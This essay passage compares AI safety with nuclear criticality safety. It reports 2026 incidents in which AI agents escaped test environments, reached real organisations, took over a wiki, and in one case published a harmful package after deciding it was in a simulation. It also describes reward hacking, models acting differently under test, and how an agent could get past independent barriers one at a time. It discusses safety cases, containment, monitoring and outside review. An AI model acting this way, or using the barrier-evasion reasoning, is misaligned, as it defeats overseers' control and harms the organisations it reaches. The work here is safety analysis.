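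Independent barriers give less protection against an agent that can search and remember. Suppose that each of two barriers has a gap on one day in a hundred, at random. A solution that escapes only when both gaps are open will do so on average once in 10,000 days, which is why double contingency works. The agent doesn't need both gaps to be open at once. It can wait about 100 days for the first gap, pass through, and wait about 100 more for the second, so it gets out after about 200 days on average. This assumes that nobody notices the agent between the barriers, so detecting it there matters as much as adding another barrier. OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation.

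A narrow escape can also make the next one more likely. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of a task, and that such attempts became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model most involved in the break-in. The safe transfers that added to the crust at Novosibirsk had the same effect. The effect may be stronger in AI training, which reinforces whatever earns rewards.

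Tests also become less reliable, since a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. All this strengthens the case for theory, because AI developers may need to predict how a model will respond to safeguards, which nuclear engineers never had to do with uranium.

The comparison can also favour AI. During one of Anthropic's incidents, its newest model found evidence that the system it had entered was real, and stopped without being told to. Anthropic warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, and said it would have liked the model to stop sooner. Claude Mythos 5 had noted early in its run that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published it. Still, a model can sometimes notice a mistake about its situation, and a vessel of plutonium cannot. If a theory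 of agency showed developers how to produce this caution reliably, it would protect against some mistaken beliefs about the situation, which the theory of chain reactions could do only through the shape of equipment. This is a weakness in step 3, because a good theory of agency could supply part of the protection that the accidents suggest must come from elsewhere.

### Whether people could learn from the accidents

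Most excursions were local and self-limiting, so the industry could learn from them. Los Alamos, for example, stopped doing criticality experiments by hand after Slotin's death.

Supporters of iterative engineering, such as Paul Christiano, can fairly cite this. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a similar method of building tests, running them throughout training and release, and expanding them as capabilities grow. In 2026 lessons passed between companies faster than they had between Soviet plants. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. Another building at Mayak still had no alarm four years after the 1953 accident.

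But the nuclear industry had many accidents before they became rare. If the worst AI failure allowed no second try, as Yudkowsky argues, people could not learn from it as the industry learned from its accidents, and a simple operating mistake would matter more than it ever did in a plutonium plant.

In its first review, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. If each run carried the same independent risk, a 99 per cent chance of no such failure in that many runs would require a rate of about one in 14 million, which is 600 times lower. The assumption is crude, since a handful of faulty set-ups caused all six failures, and none of the six came near catastrophe. But the calculation shows how much lower a company's failure rate would have to be if a single failure were irreversible.

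The two sides differ mainly on whether there would be a second try, and neither the accidents nor the 2026 incidents can settle that. The accidents show how an industry learns when it survives its mistakes. Some AI developers are also unsure that good goals would be enough. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, and those demonstrations would have to work before any failure occurred.

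### Safety cases before training

Other hazardous industries use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring such documentation earlier, before a company continues any training run that rewards its most advanced models for success at tasks.

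*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Any senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to stop every run that relies on that case.

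People who compare AI with nuclear safety disagree about how far the comparison goes. The Singapore Consensus presents reactor standards as a model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubts it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI's doubt is justified for the physics, since no one can calculate a counterpart of k for a new model. But some nuclear safety documents failed for reasons that better physics would not have fixed. The Idaho plant's 1974 review was much like a safety case, and the plant did not maintain the safeguards the review called for. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says OpenAI's list would be a great improvement, but he doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusts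 the method of listing risks. Criticality analysts had the same difficulty in deciding which abnormal conditions were "credible".

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use and that its new requirements had slowed releases. The company said it could not yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depended heavily on containment and monitoring. The Los Alamos experimenters made a similar choice when they moved a quarter of a mile from their assemblies, but distance would protect less well against a system that can look for a way out.

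### What would be needed besides theory

Developers would have to measure the system itself rather than rely on its documents. In Idaho, a sample would have shown that the solution was diluted, but nobody took one. A test of the network connection would have shown Anthropic that its machines were online. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape from their test environments, which is like measuring the tank walls every week. These tests can reveal only the gaps that those models can find, so a stronger model might find others.

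Safety margins should be large enough to allow for a common mistake, as when a batch limit leaves room for a double charge. OpenAI's rule that its most advanced models train without live internet access is such a margin, since it limits what an agent can reach if another safeguard fails. The company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which performed worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within a task's limits.

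Training has to reach the people who respond to alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, and its new rule requires responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule is sound, but it will work only if most alerts are real, because people learn to wait when alarms are frequent, as they did at the Idaho plant in 1959.

Independent checks need people who can look where the company would prefer they didn't. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), was based on a single internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*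 argues that the Hugging Face review was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the reviewers again. That overstates the problem, since the review reached findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but reviewers who depend on an invitation have a reason to be cautious about criticizing the company that an ordinary inspector doesn't have.

Access improved later in the year. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz says this falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We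 need to act*, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements. Such a law would need inspectors as well as rules, because JCO had a licence but its regulator made no regular inspections for seven years.

Companies also need to report failures that did no harm. METR wants them to log incidents of misbehaviour and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Mowshowitz would count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, much as Los Alamos records infractions that never came near criticality. Voluntary reporting has been uneven. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it.

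Public records of AI incidents contain little detail. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the entry on Anthropic's cases in the OECD's incident monitor, has a summary that was written by an AI system. For most of the plant accidents, McLaughlin and colleagues published the mass, volume and shape of the material, so anyone could repeat the calculation. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the full transcripts and the exact set-up of the test. In July Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had entered.
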